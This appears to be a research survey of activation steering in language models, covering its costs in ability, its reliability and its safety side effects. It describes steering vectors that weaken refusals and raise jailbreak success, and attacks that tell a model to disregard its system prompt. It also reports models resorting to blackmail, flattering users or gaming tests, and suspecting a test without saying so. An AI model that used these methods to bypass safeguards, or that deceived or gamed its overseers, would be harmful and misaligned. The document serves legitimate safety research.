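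Direct steering optimization goes further and trains the edit to reduce a measure of bias. It has been applied to models that answer questions about images, such as which person in a picture is the doctor. For each occupation o, let Δ(o) be the gap between the model's treatment of men and women. Training looks for the edit that minimizes

average of |Δ(o)| over all occupations + λ × (size of the edit)

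while keeping the model's answer probabilities within a set distance of the original ones. The absolute value matters because opposite biases would otherwise cancel. A gap of +0.2 for doctors and −0.2 for nurses averages to zero, but the average absolute gap is 0.2. The penalty on size favours edits that change few of the model's internal values, and the limit on the answer probabilities restricts side effects.

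This objective is lowest when the model treats men and women equally, so it penalizes overcorrection like that of the contrastive vector on Llama-3.2-3B. However, the edit is limited by what the objective measures. Equal rates for men and women don't ensure that the model identifies the right person, and an edit trained on gender and occupation may do nothing about race or age.

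## Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning, and tests of reliability

Steering vectors improved Mistral 7B's accuracy on questions about social bias more than an instruction to be fair did. But that comparison covered only one model and one kind of task, and the researchers who ran it had made the vectors themselves. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and a range of steering methods on hundreds of concepts, using the same protocol for all of them. Prompting did best, and the standard steering vector did badly.

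### The AxBench test

AxBench asks a model to carry out an ordinary instruction while working a given concept, such as terms related to apple trees, into its answer. The concepts come from automatically written descriptions of features that sparse autoencoders found in two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method can learn a concept from 72 answers that contain it and 72 that don't. The researchers then try the method at several strengths on ten new instructions, using five to choose the strength and the other five to score the method.

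Another language model judges each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept (c), how well it follows the instruction (i) and how fluent it is (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

or 0 if any of the three is 0. A fluent answer full of apple trees that only half follows the instruction scores 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If it ignores the instruction completely it scores 0, and so does a perfect answer that never mentions apple trees. A method therefore can't do well by pushing as hard as possible.

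The scores are averages over two layers in each of the two models. Prompting scored 0.894. Another language model wrote the prompts, which could include worked examples. LoReFT, a small trained edit, scored 0.741, and a method that trains a single direction scored 0.543. The difference in means scored 0.239, and sparse autoencoders scored 0.165.

AxBench counts LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it leaves the model's weights alone and edits activations:

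h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

Here R picks out a few directions, and the edit replaces Rh, the activation's components along them, with Wh + b, which is calculated from the same activation. This is clamping with a target that depends on the input. The gap between 0.741 and 0.239 therefore partly reflects a difference between two kinds of representation engineering.

The result for sparse autoencoders also depended on how researchers chose and labelled the features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used a supervised procedure for this instead of relying on the existing descriptions. Sparse autoencoders then came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that uses low-rank adapters. So the features were usable for steering, and much of the original weakness came from matching them poorly to concepts.

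### Training the vector on answers

Several of the AxBench researchers then tried to close the gap with prompting. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, train a vector on pairs of answers to the same instruction. Let y be an ordinary answer and y′ one that contains the concept, and let ℓ be an answer's average log probability per token with the vector added. Training minimizes

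−log σ(Δ), where Δ = β ℓ(y′) − ℓ(y) and σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−Δ)

This loss falls as the steered model comes to favour y′. The weight β is the unsteered model's total log probability for y minus that for y′, with a minimum of 1. If these log probabilities are −40 and −90, β is 50. Training therefore gives the most weight to answers that the unsteered model would almost never give.

A second loss of the same form trains the vector for suppression. The researchers remove the activation's component along the vector wherever that component is positive, and the loss is lower when the model then prefers the ordinary answer. They also vary the coefficient at random during training so that the vector works at more than one strength.

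An earlier method, BiPO, compares each answer's probability in the steered model with its probability in the unsteered model. Wu and colleagues suspect that this comparison keeps the steered model too close to its usual behaviour to allow drastic changes, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in answers about programming. Their method, reference-free preference steering (RePS), drops the comparison, although it still uses the unsteered model to set β.

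The table gives AxBench scores, averaged over two sets of concepts for each of the smaller models. "Likelihood" means training the vector only to make answers that express the concept more probable.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 | 1.49 | 1.55 |
| Vector, difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 | – | – |
| Vector, BiPO | 0.19 | 0.20 | – | – |
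| Vector, likelihood | 0.62 | 0.68 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.44 |

Scores for the two larger models aren't comparable with the rest, because Wu and colleagues used fewer concepts and allowed longer answers when testing them. Within each column, the best trained edits beat prompting only on the smallest model. The single vector performed better on the larger models than LoRA and LoReFT, which have more trainable parameters, though the researchers say a longer search for good settings might have helped those two methods. They had already made 168 training runs for each combination of method and objective on the larger models. A comparison of the compute needed for a vector and for a prompt should include those runs.

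### The operation and the estimate

A steering vector can fail because adding a constant vector is too crude an edit for the task, or because the researcher calculated the wrong vector. Hewitt distinguishes these two causes in his note *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators*. The form is the kind of edit, such as adding a vector, and the estimator is the procedure used to find the vector. He cites the note and the papers on BiPO and RePS to support his view that gradient descent finds better vectors than a difference in means.

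The table supports most of this. The rows for single vectors all use essentially the same form, and on the two smaller models the average score is 0.24 with a difference in means, 0.65 with likelihood training and 0.72 with RePS. Most of the improvement came from training the vector on answers, and relatively little from the new RePS objective. RePS scored 0.01 higher than likelihood training at 12 billion parameters and 0.04 higher at 27 billion.

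BiPO doesn't fit Hewitt's account, since it also uses gradient descent and did slightly worse than the difference in means. Evidently, a poor objective can cancel the advantage of training. The comparison also put the difference in means at a disadvantage. In AxBench, the answers with the concept and those without it responded to different instructions, so the difference between their averages may partly reflect the instructions. RePS, by contrast, had matched pairs. Im and Li got more favourable results for the difference in means, but they used matched pairs and compared it only with other vectors calculated from recorded activations.

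It is harder to tell whether steering vectors still trail prompting because they only add a constant vector. On Gemma-2-9B with RePS training, LoReFT makes a richer edit but scored 0.76, the same as the constant vector and well below prompting's 1.07. This is evidence against addition being the main limit. But LoReFT's performance collapsed on the 27-billion-parameter model, which suggests that it is difficult to train, so its score may not reflect what richer edits can achieve.

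*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) trains the steering coefficient jointly with the vector instead of searching for it afterwards.

Some good steering vectors may also need no training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, steered with the fixed vectors that individual feed-forward neurons write into the residual stream, like the columns that Astra edited in Qwen. They used either a Claude agent or a similarity search to choose neurons, based on which passages activate them and what they contribute to the output. In open models, these vectors steered about as well as trained methods. If this also holds on tasks like AxBench's, the low score for the difference in means reflects a weakness of averaging activations, and gradient descent is not the only way to avoid it.

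### Users who override the prompt

Wu and colleagues also tested whether their vectors could keep a concept out of an answer. They rewrote ordinary requests so that the model would tend to include the concept, then either subtracted the vector or used a system prompt to tell the model to avoid the concept. (A system prompt contains the operator's instructions and is sent along with the user's message.) The score replaces c with 2 − c. Prompting again scored higher, at 1.30 against 1.04 for the RePS vector on Gemma-3-12B and 1.26 against 1.03 on Gemma-3-27B.

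The RePS vector did better than the system prompt when the user told the model to disregard the system prompt, reversing the earlier order. This test used 20 behaviours that a program can check, such as including a telephone number in the answer. On the 12-billion-parameter model, the system prompt scored 0.43 and the RePS vector 0.87. On the 27-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.28 and 0.73. Larger models resisted this attack less well when protected only by a prompt, which the researchers explain by saying that better models also follow the user's instructions better. Repeating the system prompt after the user's message lowered the prompt's scores to 0.17 and 0.14.

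Repeating the system prompt did help against a different attack, in which the user's message contained many example exchanges that broke the rule. On Gemma-3-12B, the repeated prompt did about as well as the vector, and both did much better than a system prompt placed only at the start. However, the repeated prompt tended to leak into the answers, which an operator may not want.

This is a practical argument for steering, because users can't switch off a vector by asking the model to. But both attacks were designed to defeat written instructions. An attacker who knew about the vector would look for prompts that change its effect, and the jailbreak experiments showed how well such a search can work.

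### Inputs on which a vector fails or reverses

AxBench reports averages, which can hide a vector that works on some inputs and backfires on others. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, made this an early topic of research. They measured steerability, which later work has adopted. For a question with a wanted and an unwanted answer, let

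m = logit of the wanted answer − logit of the unwanted answer

They define steerability as the slope of the best-fit line of m against the coefficient. A slope of 0.5 means that each unit of the coefficient raises the wanted answer's score by 0.5 relative to the other answer's.

If a vector has a slope of 1 on six questions and −0.5 on four others, its average slope is 0.4. A researcher who reported only the average would call the vector a success, even though a larger coefficient makes the model worse on four of the ten questions. Tan and colleagues found this kind of variation in practice. They also found that vectors could lose their effect after ordinary changes to the prompt, such as a different system prompt. Steerability depended more on the dataset than on the model, which suggested that some concepts are hard to capture with this method.

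Changing the style of the training prompts doesn't make steering vectors reliable. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared seven types of prompt for extracting vectors and examined whether the activations could explain the failures. In Llama models, vectors worked better when the individual activation differences pointed in directions similar to their average.

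In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested whether three steering methods work beyond the few models on which they were first reported. One was DoLa, which contrasts the predictions of later and earlier layers. The other two extract a task from examples in a prompt and apply it by editing activations. Effectiveness again varied substantially across models. None of the three is the contrastive vector method used in most safety research, so the study gives reason for caution about results from a handful of models, but little basis for estimating how often contrastive vectors fail.

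### Predicting success from the training activations

If the dataset matters most, researchers might be able to recognize a bad vector before using it. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* tests this on 38 multiple-choice datasets: 26 on personality and views, 5 on truthfulness and 7 on safety. Bhattarai and Alhanai calculated a difference-in-means vector from half of each dataset and measured steerability on the other half. They did this at many layers of six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, the largest with 14 billion parameters.

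The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, where μ is the difference in means:

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (total variance of wanted activations + total variance of unwanted activations)

Total variance is the sum of the variances along every coordinate. If the two averages are 2 apart and the variances add up to 1, the ratio is 4. If the variances add up to 16 instead, the ratio falls to 0.25, reflecting the heavy overlap between the two groups.

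Across all the models and datasets, the correlation between this ratio and steerability was 0.76, so the ratio accounts for 58 per cent of the variation. Within individual models, the correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.82. It was still 0.74 after the researchers removed average differences between datasets, and also after they removed differences between layers. The rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme values, was lower, at 0.56, after controlling for dataset. The average cosine between μ and each pair's difference predicted steerability nearly as well as the ratio, but the number of dimensions the differences occupied was a poor predictor.

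*What Can We Actually Steer?* finds that the gap between the two groups doesn't predict success. This needn't contradict the correlation, because a large gap can come with a large scatter, and the ratio takes both into account. Part of the correlation may reflect the length of μ, though. If researchers add μ without scaling it to a standard length, a longer μ shifts the activations more for each unit of the coefficient, so the slope rises with ‖μ‖ even if the direction is no better. Repeating the test with vectors of equal length would show how much of the 0.76 correlation is due to length.

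Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial activations with a known right direction. Each activation was a multiple of that direction plus a random mixture of others. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely μ matched the right direction, but only −0.33 with the number of other features present and almost none with how much the feature directions overlapped. In this setting, a high ratio means that the averages found the right direction. But the construction assumes that the concept has a direction, and Hewitt's examples show that real models don't always work that way.

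Screening datasets and layers with the ratio takes little compute because it requires no steered runs. The ratio doesn't show whether steering will damage the text, which the study didn't measure. The study also didn't test vectors trained on answers, the kind that did best on AxBench.

### From an instruction-tuned model to a reasoning model

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Liu and Sreedhar's *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same architecture but learned from a larger model's written reasoning. It uses 470 questions that tempt people into known errors of judgement, such as ignoring how common something is in the population. The lure rate is the share of questions on which the model gives the tempting wrong answer.

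Liu and Sreedhar trained a linear classifier on activations from just before the model starts its answer, and used the classifier's direction as a steering vector. On the three kinds of question where the models were most vulnerable, changing the coefficient from −5 to +5 steadily lowered Llama's lure rate from 69 to 31 per cent, with no incoherent answers. The same procedure changed the reasoning model's lure rate by at most 5 points, with no consistent trend, at any of the four layers they tried, including the one where the classifier worked best.

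The reasoning model still made many of these errors, at least on two kinds of question, so steering still had errors to correct. A classifier could also still detect the distinction in the model's activations. This is another case in which a direction that can be used to detect a concept doesn't control it. Here the two models differ mainly in their training.

The cause is less clear. A vector of length 1 may simply be too short for the reasoning model. In one follow-up test, the edit barely changed the model's predictions while the model processed the prompt. The direction may also stop being relevant as the reasoning proceeds, since Liu and Sreedhar found that a linear classifier could separate the two kinds of answer better at some points in the reasoning than at others. They limit their conclusion to constant vectors of this kind and don't rule out effects from stronger or context-dependent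 edits. Astra's context-dependent edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B is evidence that such edits can greatly affect a model's reasoning.

### How the field evaluates itself

Wehner and colleagues surveyed published comparisons and found that representation engineering tends to control behaviour more effectively than prompting, fine-tuning or methods that adjust the choice of tokens, usually with little loss of general ability. This conclusion is very different from AxBench's.

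A tally of published comparisons reflects the choices made in each paper. Researchers who propose a steering method choose the task, tune their own method and often spend less effort on the prompt. Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, object that most steering methods are trained and tested on datasets made for that method, and often not tested on earlier papers' datasets or common benchmarks. AxBench at least put serious effort into the prompt, but it has its own bias, since following a prompt that names a concept is about the easiest thing one can ask of a chat model. Wehner and colleagues themselves conclude that the field needs benchmarks for thorough comparisons. They also list steering several concepts at once, long answers and unfamiliar inputs among the things that must improve before the methods are usable in practice.

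The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of task. Many studies, including *Signatures of Steerability*, score the probabilities of two fixed answers, which takes little compute and gives exact results. But Im and Li's ranking of methods changed when the model wrote freely. Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, therefore scored both answer probabilities and free writing to compare three ways of finding vectors for Qwen3-14B, on seven sets of questions about risks from advanced AI.

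Even a model's written answers may be a poor guide to its behavior if they only describe what it would do. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors in nine ways and applied the same vectors at the same strength while four open models either filled in a questionnaire about risk or performed a task that involved taking risks. The directions that changed the models' self-reports were largely separate from those that changed their behavior. A vector that makes a model choose "I avoid risks" on a questionnaire may thus have little effect on its decisions. This is a problem because the field often tests traits such as power-seeking with multiple-choice questions.

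### When a vector has a case over a prompt

For most everyday uses, prompting is a better choice than steering. The blogger Sean Goedecke points out that prompts also change a model's activations, and that their wording already gives very fine control over them. Steering needs less data than fine-tuning, but a prompt needs no examples, no access to the model's internals and no search for the right layer to steer.

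A steering vector also takes up no space in the prompt, whereas a system prompt with worked examples can be long, and the model must process it with every new conversation. An operator can adjust the vector's strength in small steps, which is difficult with words, although the effect may not grow evenly with the coefficient. The results on users who override the system prompt suggest that steering could also help in products where some users will try to talk the model out of its instructions. Wehner and colleagues report that steering can be combined with other methods for stronger control.

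The most important case for safety is a model that would not follow the instruction. Prompting a deceptive model to be honest may have no effect, while editing its activations doesn't require it to follow an instruction. AxBench doesn't test this case, because its models follow prompts to write about topics such as apple trees.

Most of these comparisons used open models with between 2 and 32 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models. In Gemma, trained edits could match prompting at 2 billion parameters but not at 9, 12 or 27 billion, which gives some reason to expect prompting to keep its lead on ordinary tasks as models grow. The larger Gemma models were also easier to persuade to ignore their system prompts, so steering vectors' advantage over prompting with uncooperative users may grow too.

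## Side effects on safety and ability

A steering vector can have unintended effects on a model's behaviour. In 2023, Zou and colleagues extracted directions for six emotions from LLaMA-2-Chat-13B and then gave the model 500 harmful instructions. Without steering, or with the sadness vector added, it complied with none of them. With the happiness vector added, it complied with all of them.

The sadness result shows that not every emotion vector stops the model from refusing. Zou and colleagues compare the effect of happiness to psychological findings that people in a good mood are more willing to do what others ask. A simpler explanation is that cheerful text rarely turns into a refusal. In their example, the steered model first says how thrilled it is to help and continues in excited exclamations, so full compliance doesn't mean that every answer was useful to a criminal.

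*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar link in a much newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It found that the model's emotion vectors change how often it resorts to blackmail, flatters users or games its tests.

### Vectors for compliance and formatting

Many developers want a model that refuses less or follows a format. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) made a vector for each of these aims in three chat models, using examples that contained no harmful requests. They derived the compliance vector from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with the start of a refusal and the start of a helpful answer. They derived the format vector from questions with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, a standard data format.

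The compliance vector reduced refusals of harmless requests from 18 to 1 per cent in Gemma-7B, from 9 to 6 in Llama-2-7B and from 2 to 0 in Llama-3-8B, and the format vector raised the share of valid JSON by 6 to 13 percentage points. But when Xiong and colleagues gave the models 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, the compliance vector raised Llama-3's attack success rate from 2 to 38.5 per cent. That harm far outweighs the benefit of no longer refusing 2 of 100 harmless requests. The format vector raised Llama-2's attack success rate from 0 to 11.5 per cent.

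Steering also helped attackers who had no access to the vector. One automated attack, which rewrites each request in response to the model's answers, succeeded 77 per cent of the time against unsteered Llama-2, 95 per cent with the compliance vector and 89 per cent with the format vector. Two other attacks also worked more often on the steered model, but Xiong and colleagues tried them on only 50 requests, and the format vector led to just two or three extra successes.

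The compliance result is less surprising than it looks, because the compliance vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed. The format vector is better evidence that a harmless aim can weaken safety. Xiong and colleagues suggest how this could happen. Suppose the model refuses when its activation's reading along a harmfulness direction w is above some threshold. Adding αv changes that reading to

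w·h + α(w·v)

If the model refuses when the reading along w is above 2, and a harmful request has a reading of 3, then steering with α(w·v) = −1.5 lowers the reading to 1.5 and the model no longer refuses. This can happen even if the examples used to compute v don't mention harm, as long as v points partly away from w.

Xiong and colleagues also found that steering changed the model's predictions most in the first few tokens of an answer. Whether the model refuses depends largely on these tokens, because a model that has written "Sure, here is" tends to continue answering. In a two-dimensional map of late-layer activations, about 60 per cent of harmful prompts moved to the harmless side under either vector. The map is weaker evidence because the method used to draw it distorts distances, and because the two vectors moved almost the same share of prompts even though the compliance vector did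 more damage.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested this geometric explanation on a wider range of vectors. They steered six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using difference-in-means vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and claiming self-awareness. They gave the steered models harmful requests, either alone or with one of two simple jailbreaks. One forbids apologies and refusals, and the other makes the model start its answer with a set sentence.

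Without a jailbreak, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With a jailbreak, steering raised the rate by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the trait. In Qwen2.5-14B, the self-awareness vector alone raised the rate from 4 to 42 per cent, and adding a jailbreak raised it to 80 per cent.

A trait's meaning poorly predicted the effect of steering towards it. Steering towards sycophancy made the models easier to jailbreak, as one might expect, but steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights made them harder to jailbreak. The latter also made the Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests, the same kind of side effect seen in the Vicuna experiment.

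Li and colleagues then calculated a refusal direction r, the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones, and measured each vector's cosine similarity to it. In five of the six models, vectors that pointed towards r lowered the attack success rate and vectors that pointed away raised it, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95 under the set-sentence jailbreak. The smallest model showed no relationship. The reported significance levels imply that each model's correlation is based on only about nine vectors.

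To test whether the overlap causes the effect, Li and colleagues removed each vector's component along r before steering. This reduced the average change in attack success by only 11 to 25 per cent, depending on the model. In Qwen2.5-14B under the set-sentence jailbreak, the average change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. The overlap is therefore much more useful for predicting which vectors are dangerous than for explaining why. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may depend on several directions and that later layers may rebuild the removed component. Another possibility is that vectors that overlap with r also share some other property that affects refusal.

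Other researchers have found a weaker connection or none. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) reports that a vector's similarity to the refusal direction did not correlate positively with its measured effect on refusal. Both groups tested Qwen2.5-7B, so the choice of models can't fully explain the conflict. But their measurements differed. Ong and colleagues had a language model score refusal in answers to everyday and borderline requests, whereas the strongest correlations in the other study came from jailbreaks.

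*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reports 1,176 measurements of how steering one behaviour affected another. The similarity between the two behaviours' vectors correlated with the effect at 0.29, and it helped to predict the effect's direction but not its size. Operators therefore can't treat low similarity to the refusal direction as proof that a vector is safe. Even in Li and colleagues' experiment, most of the effect remained after they set the similarity to zero.

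### Spill-over between other behaviours

Steering can also change behaviours other than refusal. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 18 datasets that covers refusal, two kinds of bias, two kinds of hallucination (contradicting a given text and inventing facts), social behaviour, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgement. They steered three models with five methods to reduce bias, hallucination or refusal, and each time ran the tests for all the other behaviours.

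They calculate two numbers, using scores between 0 and 1. The first measures success on the behaviour they steered:

effectiveness = average of (steered score − original score) / (1 − original score)

Raising a score from 0.80 to 0.85 closes a quarter of the gap to a perfect score, so its effectiveness is 0.25. The second number, which they call entanglement, measures the change in everything else:

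entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

If three other scores change by +0.03, −0.04 and 0, entanglement, the root mean square of these changes, is about 0.029. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling, but an accidental improvement then raises entanglement as much as an equal loss.

Reasoning barely changed, with average entanglement below 2 per cent. The largest losses, up to 76 per cent, were in social behaviours such as flattering users or prolonging conversations. Some effects went in opposite directions in different models. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right. In Qwen2.5-7B, an edit that reduced bias in answers about people could increase agreement with openly toxic statements. Bias steering was also weak, with effectiveness below 20 per cent.

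Siu and colleagues steered models to suppress refusal, so their refusal results describe an attack rather than the side effects of a safety measure. The best methods suppressed refusal well, and suppression often damaged moral judgement too, by up to 26 per cent. Anyone who holds an open model's weights has the access needed to weaken its refusals in this way.

Ong and colleagues measured spill-over in finer detail. They defined 67 behaviours, from conciseness to detecting harmful intent, and found working vectors for about 50 of them in each of three models. They steered with each vector at five strengths and had a judge model score every answer for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. They measured the effect of steering one behaviour on another as the slope of the second behaviour's score against the steering strength.

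On average, a steering vector significantly changed 22 to 33 other behaviours, depending on the model. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the range of strengths that left the text readable, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007. Much of this came from a single pattern, in which the model becomes more elaborate or more terse, which explained about 64 per cent of the variation. For example, a vector for initiative also makes explanations longer. But roughly half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged after Ong and colleagues removed that pattern.

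The effects were often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26 per cent had effects with opposite signs. Cosine similarity can't predict this asymmetry because it has only one value for each pair.

Ong and colleagues therefore predict side effects in another way. From ordinary, unsteered answers they fit a matrix W that predicts later-layer activations from those at the steered layer, and a probe r for each behaviour. The predicted effect of vector v on that behaviour is

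r·(Wv)

For the largest predicted effects, this method predicted the right sign in 68 to 78 per cent of cases, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common sign. It can help a developer decide what to test first, but it is too inaccurate to replace testing.

### Broad misalignment from narrow training data

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, show that a steering vector can produce this effect in a model that was never fine-tuned on such examples. They fine-tuned a copy of a model on insecure code, ran the copy and the original on the same programming requests, and averaged the differences in their activations. They then added this average to the original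 model's activations.

An answer counted as misaligned if it was both harmful and coherent. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests in areas such as disinformation and violence, Qwen3.5-27B gave such answers 0 per cent of the time before fine-tuning, 20 per cent after fine-tuning and 23 per cent with the vector. For Qwen2.5-32B the rates were 2, 22 and 58 per cent. Vectors from fine-tuning on bad medical or financial advice also produced harmful answers, while vectors from secure code had no comparable effect. The danger therefore came from the training data behind the vector, so the result doesn't suggest that every vector misaligns a model.

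Cao and colleagues conclude that steering is generally worse than the fine-tuning it came from. But in these tests they multiplied the average difference by 3, so they were comparing fine-tuning with an amplified copy of its effect. When they varied the strength on Qwen3.5-27B, adding the difference once produced misaligned answers 0.3 per cent of the time. The rate reached 37 per cent at a multiple of 2.5. It fell to 0 at a multiple of 5, but only 4 of 313 answers were coherent enough to count, so this result is not evidence that the model was safe.

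The tests also consist of harmful requests, so they mainly show that the model stopped refusing. Emergent misalignment usually refers to stranger behavior, such as hostile or power-seeking answers to innocent questions, and a model can behave this way while still refusing direct requests for harm. There is strong evidence that steering causes a broad loss of refusals, but weaker evidence that it makes a model behave badly more generally.

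### How much ability steering costs

Wolf and colleagues' theorem predicts that helpfulness falls with the square of the coefficient. The bias vectors for Mistral 7B lowered its MMLU score by 3.8 points at a coefficient of 1.6. Raj asks how strongly one can steer a model before the loss exceeds a fixed limit. He made difference-in-means vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

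For each behaviour he first chose the layer where steering had the most effect. He then looked for the coefficient with the largest effect that met the condition

lowest plausible change in accuracy ≥ −budget

on each of three benchmarks: MMLU, the science questions of ARC-Challenge and the common-sense questions of HellaSwag. "Lowest plausible" means the lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval. The budgets were 1, 3 and 5 percentage points, and the best result at each budget forms what he calls the behaviour–capability frontier. He then fixed the settings and checked them on new questions, where a vector survived if it still changed the behaviour and still met the budget.

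| Budget | Settings with any steering, out of 56 | Survived on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (38%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (73%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (77%) |

Steering had a stable effect on behaviour, moving the probability of the chosen answer by an average of 12.5 points on the questions used for tuning and 12.4 on new ones. At the strictest budget, most failures came from the ability tests.

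Some of those failures may be statistical. If steering changed the result on 6 per cent of 1,500 questions, equally often for better and for worse, the true loss would be zero, but the margin of error would exceed one point. Raj acknowledges that this may partly explain the 1-point results. Ruling out a one-point loss would require many more questions.

Settings that met the 3-point budget still worsened performance on other measures. Accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell by an average of 10 points, although with only 64 questions the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6 per cent, and rose most where steering was strongest. *SteeringSafety* found stable reasoning scores, but the difference may be due to the test format. It uses multiple-choice questions, whereas GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution, in which small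 errors can add up.

Other problems appeared in free writing. Sycophancy rose and fell with the coefficient as intended, but hallucination increased slightly whichever way Raj steered, and steering towards refusal didn't increase refusal. In 12 of 288 sets of answers, all from Llama 3.1, at least one answer never ended.

### Ways to limit the side effects

One remedy is to train the model to tolerate steering. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, add random steering vectors to Llama-2-7B-Chat while it processes ordinary questions, and train it to predict the same tokens as the original model does without steering. The loss is

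KL(predictions of the trained model with v added ‖ predictions of the original model)

where KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. One might expect this to make the model immune to steering altogether. In practice it learned to ignore the vectors mainly on questions like those in training, and steering still affected its response to jailbreaks.

The table compares this model with the original and with one fine-tuned for harmlessness in the usual way. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the start of the harmful answer and the model continues it. MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

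| Model | Steering strength | Jailbreak success (%) | Prefill success (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3 | 92 | 6.53 |
| Original | 0.5 | 19.3 | 86 | 6.05 |
| Original | 0.75 | 17.6 | 74 | 4.67 |
| Trained to tolerate steering | 0.5 | 17.7 | 88 | 6.43 |
| Trained to tolerate steering | 0.75 | 17.6 | 74 | 5.17 |
| Harmlessness fine-tuning | 0 | 14.3 | 78 | 6.43 |
| Both kinds of training | 0.125 | 13.5 | 76 | 6.30 |

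At a steering strength of 0.5, the training recovered most of the lost quality. At 0.75, where steering did more to stop prefill attacks, it recovered only about a quarter. Ordinary fine-tuning protected the model better against jailbreaks than steering did, and combining the two added little. Stickland and colleagues see steering as a supplement to fine-tuning. The same trained model also worked with a vector against sycophancy, so a developer wouldn't have to retrain the model for every new vector.

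Another remedy is to steer only when necessary. Stickland and colleagues used Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, to choose which prompts to steer. It classified all the MT-Bench questions as safe and flagged 70 per cent of the prompts in their jailbreak test. With this filter, the original model did about as well as the specially trained model without it. A classifier that used the model's own activations needed less compute but wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the MT-Bench questions.

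Siu and colleagues also found that conditional steering usually gave a better balance between effectiveness and entanglement. It worked poorly for bias because the prompts that needed steering were too similar to ordinary prompts for the condition to separate them.

Developers can also limit the steering itself. Siu and colleagues normally reject any layer and coefficient that changes the model's predictions on harmless instructions by more than a set KL divergence. Without this limit, steering against refusal and hallucination became more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) proposes a more precise limit called COAST, which keeps the activation's length constant and searches for the least disruptive edit that still achieves a chosen amount of steering. It uses the normal spread of activations to estimate how disruptive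 each edit would be.

Changing the examples used to build the vector can also help. In a preliminary test, Xiong and colleagues included harmful prompts when they built the compliance vector. The steered models resisted attacks better than they had with the original vector, and kept the benefit on harmless requests. Xiong and colleagues also recommend testing the steered model with attacks before release, and again whenever the vector, layers or strength changes.

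## Use on the models of AI companies

Most of the experiments so far used open models, whose weights anyone can download. A company with a closed model can use steering to test the model during development or to change its answers to customers. Most of the published detail comes from Anthropic, which describes such tests in its system cards, the reports on abilities and safety tests that accompany its new models.

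### Suppressing awareness of a test

Developers often test a model with a honeypot, a staged scenario that gives it an apparent opportunity to misbehave. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle will shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. If the model recognizes the scenario as a test, its good behaviour there is poor evidence of how it would behave in ordinary use. Models sometimes mention this suspicion in their reasoning, but they may also suspect a test without saying so.

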